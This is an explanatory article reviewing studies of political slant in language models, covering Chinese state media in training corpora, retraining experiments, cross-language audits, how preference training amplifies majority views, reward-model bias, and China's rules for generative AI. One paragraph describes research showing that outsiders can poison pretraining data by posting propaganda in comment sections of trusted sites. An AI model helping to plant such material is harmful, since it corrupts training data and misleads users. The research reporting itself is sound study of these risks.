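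Most matching pages share only some passages with a state article, and a critical article that quotes a long official statement could match too, so a match doesn't mean the whole page is propaganda. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, which may be the most useful finding for developers. The rest had spread to other sites, so blocking official outlets would leave most of the copied text in the corpus. The matches remained even though CulturaX had already been cleaned and deduplicated.

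Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports that state-produced news is 41 times as common in a corpus of training text as Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure compares passages copied anywhere on the web with pages on Wikipedia's own site. When the researchers searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, which is a fairer comparison, the ratio was still about 12.

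### What commercial models have memorised

CulturaX is open, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep their training text secret. Waight and colleagues therefore tested whether the companies' models could complete phrases from state-coordinated media. They chose 1,000 distinctive 20-word phrases, gave each model the first ten words of each, and compared its continuation with the real ending. A phrase counted as memorised if less than 40% of the characters had to change to turn the continuation into the real ending.

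The five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and did at least as well on them as on common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Models usually memorise very little of their training text, so even 3% is good evidence that these five had seen the phrases before. The completion rates don't measure what share of the training text came from state media.

The models probably knew the state media phrases because they had appeared so often in the training text, rather than by guessing the endings of formulaic official language. The researchers checked how each opening continued elsewhere in CulturaX. About 6% of the openings from state media had only one continuation, compared with 44% of those from ordinary web phrases, so the state phrases were harder to guess. The models could still have learned them from pages that copied or quoted state media.

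### Retraining Llama 2

To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the researchers gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, additional pre-training on Chinese documents. Llama 2 was a sensible choice because its original training text included very little Chinese. They trained separate copies on three corpora:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from China's state-controlled press, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
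- general Chinese web pages from CulturaX, matched only by length, after removing pages that overlapped with state-coordinated media

Each copy then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a Llama 2 that had received only the post-training. If the extra Chinese text made no difference, each model should win about half of the comparisons.

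After 6,400 examples of scripted news, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This figure doesn't measure how much more pro-government its answers were. As an illustration, the researchers give answers to "Is China an autocracy?" from models retrained on 64,000 examples each.

| Model | Answer, translated from Chinese |
|---|---|
| Before the additional pre-training | "China is an autocratic country", with power concentrated in the central government |
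| After general web pages | "China is an autocratic state with a unitary political system", led by the Communist Party |
| After other state-controlled news | "China is not an autocratic country" but a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| After scripted news | "China is not an autocratic country"; its socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" and "China is a democratic country" |

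The pattern was less consistent on other questions. When asked whether Chinese local elections are fair, the original model answered that they were to a certain extent. The model trained on general web pages described them as fair and wrongly described the system as multi-party, while the one trained on other state-controlled news mentioned unfair rules.

Training on any Chinese text might make a model friendlier to China, so the comparison corpora are needed to isolate the effect of state scripts. All three corpora made the model friendlier, and the scripted articles had the strongest effect. Because general web pages also had an effect, the whole change can't be credited to the scripts. But the scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news, which suggests that scripts add something beyond the effect of ordinary Chinese news on similar subjects.

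The scripted and unscripted articles both come from a controlled press, so comparing them misses any effect they share. Many of the general web pages presumably had nothing to do with politics. A fourth corpus of independent Chinese-language political news, perhaps from Taiwan, would have given a better idea of how much of the change comes from state control.

The experiment also probably exaggerates the effect of state media on a commercial model. The Chinese articles came near the end of training, when text tends to influence a model more. In a commercial corpus, such articles would be scattered among trillions of words. The effect of the scripted articles also became smaller when the researchers translated the post-training examples into Chinese. However, they got the same overall result with Llama 3.1, a newer model.

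The change was strongest in Chinese but also reached other languages. Scripted news in Simplified Chinese had a large effect on answers in Traditional Chinese and Japanese, and a smaller effect on answers in Korean. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* links this to how many characters or parts of words the languages share. Taiwanese users who write in Traditional characters may therefore still get answers influenced by mainland state media, even if using that script also makes the answers draw more on Taiwanese text.

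### The same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from state-coordinated media in a similar way, their answers should be more favorable to China's government in Chinese than in English. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-3.5 the same political questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that the nine research assistants judging the pairs couldn't tell which answer was originally in Chinese.

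For 70 questions about China, the assistants picked the Chinese answer as more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other countries, they picked it 52.8% of the time, no different from guessing. So GPT-3.5 wasn't more positive about everything in Chinese.

A larger test used language models as judges and found the same gap in every model. GPT-4o's answers about China were more favourable in Chinese in 84.0% of comparisons, and Claude Opus's were in 88.2%. Several models were also friendlier to Russia and North Korea in Chinese. This is consistent with the influence of Chinese state media, but it could also reflect what Chinese people write about those countries for other reasons.

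The researchers then replaced their own questions with real ones that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. These included 822 prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models' answers were again friendlier in Chinese. In a small sample of WildChat prompts about Chinese politics, nearly half were requests to write something, such as a school essay. State media could therefore influence text that people hand in as their own work, as well as the answers they read.

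The researchers also compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o and found that DeepSeek gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of the questions in both languages, so language doesn't explain all of the difference in their answers. In Lim and Röttger's writing tasks, by contrast, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini were nearly equally critical of China in English. The two studies tested different versions of the models, and direct questions about leaders and institutions probably reveal a difference that a wide range of writing tasks can hide.

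### Press freedom in 37 countries

China might be a special case, so the last study looked at 37 other countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. A country's own media is more likely to have supplied much of the text in such a language. Turkmen, Vietnamese and Norwegian qualify, but English and Spanish don't because so many countries use them.

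The researchers put about 134 questions per country to four GPT and Claude models, once in the national language and once in English. The questions covered the country's leaders, institutions and political system. The researchers compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, a ranking by Reporters Without Borders. The less freedom a country's media had, the more likely the models were to give the friendlier answer in its national language. For the countries with the freest media, the answers differed little between the two languages or were slightly friendlier in English.

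The pattern generally held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It didn't appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same national languages, which rules out the possibility that a language such as Turkmen makes every government sound better.

The result is still a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also differ from Norway or Denmark in wealth, political culture and how much people write online. When a language has little online text, official pages may make up a large share of it even without censorship. The small amount of text can't be the whole explanation, because Icelandic is also a small language and Iceland's media are much freer. But 37 countries are too few to separate these possible causes.

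### Do current models do the same?

These audits tested models from 2023 and 2024, most of which their developers have since retired. The researchers therefore repeated the phrase test, the China questions and the cross-country comparison on newer models and published the results on the companion website. They didn't repeat the retraining experiment on a current model, so the direct evidence that state news can change a model's answers still comes from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1.

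All nine models in *Model Audit*, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, were friendlier to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The gap was small for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose Chinese answers were friendlier in only about 59% of comparisons, but its English answers were already strongly pro-China. One of them described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy", an official slogan.

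To compare models directly, *Cross-Model Audit* uses the Bradley–Terry method, which turns the results of many paired comparisons into a single ranking. Each model gets a strength. If two models have strengths a and b, the chance that judges find the first one's answer more favourable to China is

a / (a + b).

DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds were about 40 times those of the average model, so it should beat the average model about 98% of the time (40/41). Measuring only the gap between languages would not have revealed this.

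The cross-country pattern also appeared again. Good Authority reports it for 38 countries and the *Nature* article for 37. *Cross-National Audit* explains that the extra country is China, which the researchers added for reference using results from their separate China test.

The old and new figures are hard to compare exactly because the method changed. The new scores exclude any question that a model refused in either language. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the cross-country questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so DeepSeek's score is based on fewer and possibly less sensitive questions. Most of the new scores come from a panel of six judge models, but DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3 had only one judge in the cross-country test.

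*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state media phrases than older ones. But the newer models were told to continue the text without commenting on it, and they were allowed longer answers. These changes to the test may explain some of the increase, although larger models do generally memorise more.

### How strong is the case for state media?

The researchers argue that state control of the media is the best single explanation for all six results, though they accept that no single study proves it. The case is fairly strong for China, because text from state-controlled media appears in an open corpus, commercial models can reproduce its phrases, and adding it to an open model's training data makes the model's answers more favorable to the government. No one has shown how much of the gap in GPT or Claude comes from this text.

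Some of the gap could have other causes. Many people in China sincerely approve of their government, and their posts would make Chinese text more favourable even without scripted articles. Censorship, another form of state control, also removes criticism, which would have an effect even if the model never learned from state news. Post-training may then strengthen or weaken the result, perhaps by different amounts in each language. A developer who deleted every scripted article might therefore still find the model friendlier to Beijing in Chinese.

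A developer's training data can favor a government that the developer does not support. State outlets often publish for free, while many independent newspapers charge readers, and some are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data. A company in San Francisco that collects whatever is available may therefore end up with a corpus that is more favorable to the Chinese government than its staff are. In China, the law further limits what companies can use as training data.

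The governments may not have intended it either. The researchers write in Good Authority that they have no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence language models. China's newspaper scripts were written for Chinese readers, and the government was issuing them long before chatbots became popular. But now that officials can read about the effect in *Nature*, some may try to produce it on purpose.

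*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) shows that outsiders can get text into training data by posting it in public discussion areas on other people's websites. Much of what people post there may never reach a model, because crawlers miss it or filters remove it, so the researchers also developed a way to estimate how much survives. A developer who carefully checks which websites to trust could still take in propaganda from the comments under a reliable article.

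## What enters through human ratings and fine-tuning

Post-training uses much less text than pre-training, but developers have far more control over that text. This further training on a small, selected set of text is generally called fine-tuning. For the open model OLMo 3, Ceron and colleagues list 4.05 terabytes of pre-training text, 3 gigabytes of example answers and 810 megabytes of preference data.

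### Who writes and rates the answers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank replies for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. According to its 2022 paper, it recruited them through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI, and chose them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers in a screening test. It asked them to put helpfulness to the user first while producing training data. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) point out in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* that the contractors were mostly English speakers from the United States and Southeast Asia.

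Raters told to prefer the more helpful reply must decide for themselves what makes a political answer helpful. Trained raters disagree fairly often even on ordinary requests. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 37% and 23% from two early studies by developers.

Ryan and colleagues found that most datasets of human ratings published after InstructGPT didn't report who the raters were. Some developers had also stopped using human raters. Of the four chat models in their study, only Meta's Llama 2 Chat learned from human ratings, which Meta kept private. For the other three (Tülu 2, Starling and Zephyr), the ratings came from OpenAI's GPT-4. OpenAI's choices about what makes a good answer can therefore affect models that other organisations train. This may be one reason models from different developers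 often sound alike, though that is a guess.

More recent disclosures are uneven. OLMo 3's developer publishes both the example answers and the preference data, so Ceron and colleagues could examine them. Bladon and Bent tested models from seven other developers in 2026 but could not tell which part of post-training had changed them, because the companies disclose too little. Even a published dataset may contain little information about people. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues observe in *Value Drifts* (2025) that models often wrote the replies in widely used preference datasets, and an existing reward model scored them. Those replies had no human raters to describe, so a reader would need to know how the scoring model was trained.

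### How a 60% majority can become a 98% default

Suppose that raters compare two answers about immigration. Answer A opens with the economic benefits and answer B opens with the pressure on housing, and 60% of the raters prefer A. Developers usually turn such comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry method, which also produced the ranking of models by favourability to China. If the reward model gives the answers scores of r(A) and r(B), the chance that a rater prefers A is

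e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

For this to equal 0.6, the odds must be 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so the gap between the scores is ln 1.5, about 0.41. At this stage, the reward model represents a mild preference as a small gap, without exaggerating it.

The exaggeration comes from the next step, in which the developer trains the assistant to earn high scores. To stop it from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, the developer adds a penalty for departing from the starting model, which is usually the version that has already learned from example answers. Xiao and colleagues give the standard formula for where this training ends up. If β is the strength of the penalty, then

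final odds of A over B = starting odds × e^((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

With a penalty of 0.1, the formula multiplies the gap of 0.41 by ten, which is equivalent to raising 1.5 to the tenth power and gives about 58. An assistant that started out giving the two answers equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time, even though 40% of raters preferred the other answer.

The table shows how the final share of answer A depends on the penalty and the starting point. The raters are split 60–40 in every row.

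| Penalty strength | Starting model gives A 50% of the time | Starting model gives A 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 86% |

The model reproduces the raters' split only if it starts out equally likely to give either answer and the penalty for departing from that starting point is exactly 1. With no penalty, it would always give the answer the majority prefers, even if that majority were only 51%. Xiao and colleagues call extreme cases, in which the minority's preference virtually vanishes, "preference collapse."

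The 98% figure assumes that the reward model learns the 60–40 split exactly, that the two answers are the only ones available and are equally good in every other way, and that training runs until nothing more can be gained. The effect of a 0.1 penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. The method doesn't distinguish between a public in which 60% of people always prefer A and one in which everybody slightly prefers it, although only the first has a minority to worry about.

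Developers can soften the result by using a stronger penalty or by stopping early, which Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appears to do. The effect would also be weaker if the raters' majority favoured different sides on different questions and the reward model learned no general rule from them. A starting model that already favours one answer can help or hurt the minority. When Xiao and colleagues tested two small models, the starting model often gave one of two replies nearly all the probability, perhaps partly because the replies differed in length. A slight preference among raters can't make an answer much more likely if the starting model almost never gives it.

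### Example answers and ratings

Bhatia and colleagues tested how much each stage of post-training changes a model's stance. They trained base versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on one of two public sets of example answers. The sets were WildChat, whose replies came from OpenAI's models, and Alpaca, which contains model-written answers to everyday tasks. At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified each answer as support, neutral or oppose.

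The models quickly picked up the stance of their training examples. About 72% of the relevant WildChat replies were neutral, and training on WildChat raised the smallest Llama model's neutral score on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly within the first tenth of the training. In Alpaca, 67% of the relevant replies were supportive, and training the same model on it raised support for immigration by 15 points and left the neutral score almost unchanged. People use both datasets mainly to teach models to follow instructions, so a developer could make a model more supportive of immigration just by choosing Alpaca for its everyday tasks.

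Ratings had less effect than training on WildChat. Bhatia and colleagues trained the models further on two popular preference datasets and report "minimal to no value drift". That description seems too strong, since one training method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points and another by 20. But most of the changes they list for abortion and immigration were much smaller than those from WildChat. The likely reason is that the preferred and rejected replies usually took the same side and differed in length or tone, so choosing between them taught the models little about which side to take.

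To test the effect of ratings, the researchers had a model write pairs of replies to 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it, and always marked the same side as preferred. The outcome depended heavily on the training method. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model, raised the model's support for immigration by 53 points when support was the preferred side. PPO, the method closest to the worked example, hardly changed the model's position in either direction.

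The 98% figure assumed that the preferred side won 60% of comparisons. Here it won every one, so the formula would predict an even more lopsided result. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the lack of change to the penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes. The worked example therefore shows the result the method tends toward, but a real training run may stop far short of it.

Ceron and colleagues' figures for OLMo 3 also suggest that example answers matter. The model's pre-training text had 1.8 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 4.5 in its preference data and 6.3 in its example answers. Only 2–3% of the post-training documents had a political leaning, so the larger ratios come from a small amount of text. On five of the eight policy issues, including migration and the welfare state, the example answers took a significantly stronger stance than the pre-training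 text.

These experiments all used small open models. Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 forum post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, as a sign that example answers also shape the safety behaviour of a large commercial model. The same may or may not be true of Gemini's politics.

### Political slant in reward models

A reward model is easier to test than a chatbot because it scores any text and cannot refuse. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used three open reward models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, matched by topic. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest model, but the models also had different training data, so size may not be the cause.

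GPT-3.5 wrote the statements, which is a weakness. The researchers told it to keep each pair similar in style and length, but it may still have written the left-leaning statements in a way that reward models score highly for reasons other than their politics. The lean also varied by topic. It was strong on climate change, but right-leaning statements scored slightly higher on taxes.

Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove opinion from the ratings. They trained 12 reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using facts from Wikipedia, science questions and simple facts about the world, after removing the few examples with political content. Eleven of the 12 still gave left-leaning statements higher scores. A simple model that counted short word sequences showed no matching pattern on three of the four datasets, which suggests that shared wording was not the main cause.

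The left lean is more likely to have come from Pythia, the base model from which the researchers built all 12 reward models, than from the truth itself leaning left. The slant was among the strongest on labour unions, and science questions, such as one about the boiling point of water, have no bearing on unions. Pythia's training text also leaned left, by Ceron and colleagues' count. A reward model starts as a copy of a language model, and training on ratings may leave much of that model's outlook in place.

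Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found good evidence that a reward model's values depend partly on the model it is built on. They used ten leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, to score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had used the same ratings to build a reward model on each. The Llama version gave its highest scores to forms of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to forms of "Love". Across 27 positive versions of the question, Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The pattern reversed across 27 negative versions, which asked for things such as "the worst thing ever".

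The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical ratings and settings. The gap between Llama and Gemma narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Removing most of the gap took about 100,000 comparisons, and that number was not enough when they added a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. They also found the same difference in the base models, before any post-training. These tests use single words, and preferring "Freedom" to "Love" is not a political position. Meta and Google are also both American companies, so the difference between their models is not a difference between countries.

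This result matters for the worked example because the scores there came only from the raters. In practice, a base model's outlook can enter both through the starting model, which the penalty keeps the tuned model close to, and through the reward model that assigns the scores.

The findings on political slant are not fully consistent. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models were closest to people from the South with less formal education, which is not the group Fulay and colleagues' results would suggest. Both studies included UltraRM and a model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant, so the choice of reward models can't be the only reason their results differ.

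The two studies' results may differ because of their methods. Fulay and colleagues asked which of two statements scored higher. Elle turned the scores for every answer option into percentages and compared them with the percentages of people who chose each option. A reward model that scores all the options about equally will look most like a group whose members disagree, whatever their politics. The same problem affects comparisons between models and countries in the World Values Survey. Elle collected most of the data in 2024. Neither study shows how the reward models behind current commercial assistants behave, because companies rarely release them.

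### Which countries' opinions a model moves towards

Ryan and colleagues tested nine versions of Llama and Mistral models, from base model to finished assistant, on 245 survey questions that people in seven countries had answered. Post-training moved the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria. The base version of Llama 2 was 2.5 percentage points closer to Nigerians than to Americans, while Llama 2 Chat was 3.5 points closer to Americans. Post-training did not significantly move the models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Germany and Australia. The shifts were small, but they went in the same direction whether the models had learned from human ratings or from GPT-4's.

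The researchers also asked whether a slanted reward model passes on its slant. They collected 554 questions about countries from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the Starling reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a correlation of 0.93. The United States came second overall, after Morocco. GPT-4 had supplied the ratings used to train Starling, so the model acquired these American preferences without American raters.

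But the Starling chatbot, trained with this reward model, ranked countries much more like the Mistral base model than like the reward model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries rarely came up during the training on ratings, so the reward model could not influence those answers. An audit of a reward model can therefore find a real slant that does not appear in the chatbot's answers.

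Training on example answers made more difference in another of their tests, in which models read transcripts of a word-guessing game and had to name the secret word. Base models did about equally well with American, Indian and Nigerian English. Training one Mistral model on example answers raised its accuracy by 29 percentage points for American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers, leaving it most accurate for Americans. Later training on ratings had much less effect.

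Newer studies suggest that the direction depends on the developer's choices. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines situations in which a person's preference conflicts with what their culture expects. Post-training shifted Llama towards the person's preference, and Qwen slightly so, but it shifted DeepSeek and Mistral towards the cultural norm. DeepSeek is Chinese and Mistral is French, so the country of origin doesn't explain much here.

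*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) tests Llama 3.1 at each stage of the Tülu 3 post-training by asking it to answer World Values Survey questions as particular people from 12 countries. It reports that post-training erases differences between cultures, which is a different problem from shifting answers towards those of Americans. If every country's simulated citizens begin to sound alike, a developer cannot fix it by telling the model the user's country.

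### Seven models before and after post-training

Bladon and Bent's study is the most direct test of whether post-training creates a national preference. They compared the base and chat versions of seven open models: Llama, Gemma and Mistral from Western companies, and Qwen, Baichuan, GLM and Yi from Chinese ones. They gave each model short invented incidents involving two of eight countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace, killing the crew. One side blames a navigation error and the other says the incursion was deliberate. The model then had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably.

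A model that favours China should pick it for the first question and the other country for the second. If it picks the same country both times, it is probably reacting to the wording or the order. Bladon and Bent wrote 79 scenarios and kept the 31 in which the answers reversed as expected in at least 70% of model-language combinations. They also swapped the countries' roles and names, and ran the scenarios in English, French and Chinese.

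They measured preference from the probability the model assigned to each option rather than by counting its answers. They then took the natural logarithm of the odds, so zero means no preference. The table converts the English results for the four Chinese models back into odds, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour China.

| Model | Base, log-odds | Chat, log-odds | Base, odds | Chat, odds | Odds multiplied by |
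|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.15 | +2.91 | 0.86 | 18.4 | 21 |
| GLM 4 | −1.47 | −0.10 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 3.9 |
| Baichuan 2 | −0.25 | +0.17 | 0.78 | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Yi 1.5 | −0.47 | −0.72 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.8 |

Post-training multiplied Qwen's odds by about 21, from slightly below even to 18 to 1. The paper describes this as an "18×" shift, but 18 is the final odds, not the size of the change.

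Bladon and Bent report that six of the seven models moved towards their maker's side, with Yi as the exception. Qwen is the only Chinese model that clearly favoured China afterwards. GLM counts as moving towards China because it went from disfavouring it to being nearly neutral. All three Western models moved against China, which the study counts as moving towards their makers' side, but a model can do this without favouring its maker's country. The French model, Mistral, disfavoured France when the questions were in English (log-odds of −1.46) and favoured it only when they were in French (+0.45).

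Six out of seven models moving the same way is also weak evidence by itself. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would occur one time in eight, which is the paper's p-value of 0.125. A test that accounts for the size of the shifts gives a p-value of 0.032, but Qwen contributes more than a third of the total.

Two of the seven comparisons are doubtful. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%, and its chat version gave them 9% in English, so its scores come from a tiny part of what it was likely to write. Unlike the other six base models, GLM's already had strong preferences among countries, and post-training reduced them. Bladon and Bent suspect it may have been trained on instruction-style examples, in which case it isn't a true base model. Without GLM, the result is five out of six, with a p-value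 of about 0.22.

The models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and a larger commercial model may behave differently. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and other subjects on which Chinese companies' models differ most from the rest, so the study may understate some of those models' preferences.

The result for Qwen is much stronger than the general pattern. It held when the researchers reworded the question, and it was about as large for trade and border disputes as for politically sensitive subjects such as sovereignty and nuclear weapons. Qwen even favoured the invented country of Zhaodong, whose name sounds Chinese, and disfavoured the English-sounding Bretherland. This looks more like a general association between Chinese-sounding names and being in the right than the effect of a rule telling the model what to say about Taiwan.

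Users may see less of this preference than the odds of 18 to 1 suggest. When Bladon and Bent let the models explain their reasoning before choosing, Qwen picked China and its opponent almost equally often. Its log-odds at the moment of choosing fell to +0.84, or about 2.3 to 1. Telling Qwen to be neutral also weakened the preference without removing it. A forced choice can reveal a tendency that is much fainter in ordinary writing, as with the candidates that chatbots named in the American midterms.

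### Training text or post-training?

Training text and post-training may both affect the political slant of a model's answers. Waight and colleagues varied the training text, gave every model the same post-training, and found that extra training on Chinese state news makes a model's answers friendlier to the Chinese government. *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, by Bladon and Bent, compares models before and after post-training without varying the text. Its title seems to contradict the finding by Waight and colleagues, but neither study tested the factor that the other varied.

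The studies also asked about different things. Waight and colleagues asked whether China is an autocracy, a subject state newspapers cover extensively. The other study asked about an imaginary aircraft that China shot down, which no newspaper has reported on. A base model could have learned a flattering account of China's political system without learning to take China's side in every dispute. Post-training might then have taught it to take China's side, or extended the favorable view it already had.

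Language explains some of the difference too. State news had its strongest effect on answers in Chinese, while Bladon and Bent's main results are in English. Their figures for Chinese fit the training-text explanation better than their title does. All seven base models, which had not yet been turned into assistants, were at least slightly more favourable to China in Chinese than in English. The differences were mostly small, from 0.06 to 0.81 in log-odds, and Claude's translation of the scenarios may have contributed. But their consistent direction is what one would expect if Chinese text is more favourable to China.

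The claim in the second half of their title, that the prompt language amplifies the bias, has less support. Chinese prompts made five of the seven chat models more favourable to China, but the chat models as a group did not shift significantly more than the base models did when the language changed. Qwen became less favourable to China when prompted in Chinese, falling from +2.91 to +1.92.

The test may also miss what a base model has learned. Base models have had little practice at answering multiple-choice questions, so, as Bladon and Bent acknowledge, a near-zero score could mean that the model has no preference or that the question failed to bring one out. Six of their seven base models put nearly all their probability on the two permitted answers, but a model can choose a letter without understanding the question well enough to express a view. Ceron and colleagues used policy statements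 in many wordings and found the leanings of the finished OLMo 3 in its base model, though the signal there was weak.

Most plausibly, pre-training gives a model many associations and post-training determines which of them appear in its answers, sometimes adding new ones, as it may have done with Qwen's habit of siding with China in invented disputes. It is less clear whether humans were responsible for the effects of post-training, because Bladon and Bent could not separate the effects of ratings from those of example answers or safety training, and a model may have written many of the examples.

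Researchers could run a better test with a small open model. They would train one version on each of two mixtures of text, give copies of each version two kinds of post-training, and ask the same open questions in Chinese and English after every stage. The results would show how much the training text and the post-training each contribute, and whether post-training strengthens a lean already in the text or can reverse it.

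## What governments require models to say or leave out

Developers control what goes into post-training, so a government that wants to influence a model's answers can pressure the developer. China does this openly, with rules about what a public chatbot may write. The United States government has mainly set conditions for the models its own agencies buy.

### China's Measures and the standard behind them

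China's main legal text on model output is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires "core socialist values" and bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. A developer can probably recognise a call to overthrow the system, but "harming the nation's image" is much vaguer and could cover an accurate account of a famine.

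Article 17 covers services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a description that fits almost any popular chatbot. Before releasing such a service, a company must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Pan and Xu cite official figures showing that 238 services completed this filing in 2024. Article 21 makes violations punishable under existing laws, such as the Cybersecurity Law, and the CAC can fine companies or shut them down.

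The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets limits on how many bad answers a model may give. This national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended rather than mandatory, but a company would take a risk by ignoring it because its stated purposes include supporting the filing process. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, along with state bodies such as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

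The standard lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Violating socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harming the national image, obscenity |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender, region or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected work, revealing trade secrets |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invading privacy |
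| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate medical information |

Much of this list would look ordinary in an American company's policy. The politically distinctive items, separatism and harm to the national image, are in the first group, alongside terrorism and pornography.

### Limits on training text

The standard applies to training text as well as answers. Before collecting from a source, which can be a single website, a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it contains any of the risks in the first four groups, the company may not use that source. The company must check again after collection and then filter whatever it keeps.

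Suppose a Taiwanese newspaper's website has 100,000 articles, of which 6,000 describe Taiwan as a country. If the company counts those as separatism, it must drop the whole site, including the 94,000 articles about baseball, recipes and the weather. A model trained under this rule could have less information about Taiwan in general. Articles from state newspapers will presumably pass the check easily, which gives companies another reason to use them.

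Companies that use foreign text must also combine it "reasonably" with domestic text, though the standard gives no ratio. "Foreign" here includes text from Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

In China, people who label data must be trained in the relevant laws and pass an assessment before they start. For labels meant to make a model safer, a second person must approve every item. Labelers at the same company may agree on political questions partly because they all learned the same rules.

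### Questions a model must refuse and questions it must answer

The standard requires at least 90% of a model's sampled output to be free of all 31 risks. It counts only what the model produces directly, before any other processing, so a company can't meet the requirement by adding a filter to a model that fails it. The political limits have to be in the model itself, and they will still be there when someone in another country downloads it.

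This may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 can state Beijing's position on Taiwan even without the website's filter. DeepSeek released the model before the standard took effect, but the standard builds on a technical document the same committee published in February 2024. The company may therefore have been trying to meet similar expectations.

A model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously designed to draw out illegal content. It must answer all others. An appendix, which the standard labels "for reference", describes three sets of test questions that a company should write and update at least once a month:

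- at least 2,000 questions to test the content of answers, with 50 or more for each political or discrimination risk
- at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, with 20 or more for each of those same risks
- at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, on subjects including China's political system, beliefs, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs"

The last set makes it harder for a model to comply by refusing all political questions. A model fails if it refuses to tell a student how China's political system works, or if it answers by calling for multi-party elections. The official answer is the easiest one to train a model to give. This could be why some Chinese models recite government slogans where others would change the subject, although nobody has tested this explanation directly.

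The appendix also recommends a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly. Keyword matching can't distinguish a call for independence from a history lesson about one, so a company that relies heavily on it will probably block both.

Much less information is available about how officials test models in practice. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, which reports that "specialized CAC teams conducted compliance audits" with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. This outside account doesn't include which questions the teams asked or how many wrong answers they allowed.

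The CAC also published an account of its campaign against the misuse of AI, which ran from April to July 2025. It reported that the developer Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that the security company 360 had become better at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content. The CAC has an interest in describing its own campaign as a success. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that the government can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

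### What Chinese models refused

Pan and Xu's study best shows how these rules might look to a user. They drew their 145 questions from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They put every question to most of the nine models in 100 separate conversations, in a random order each time.

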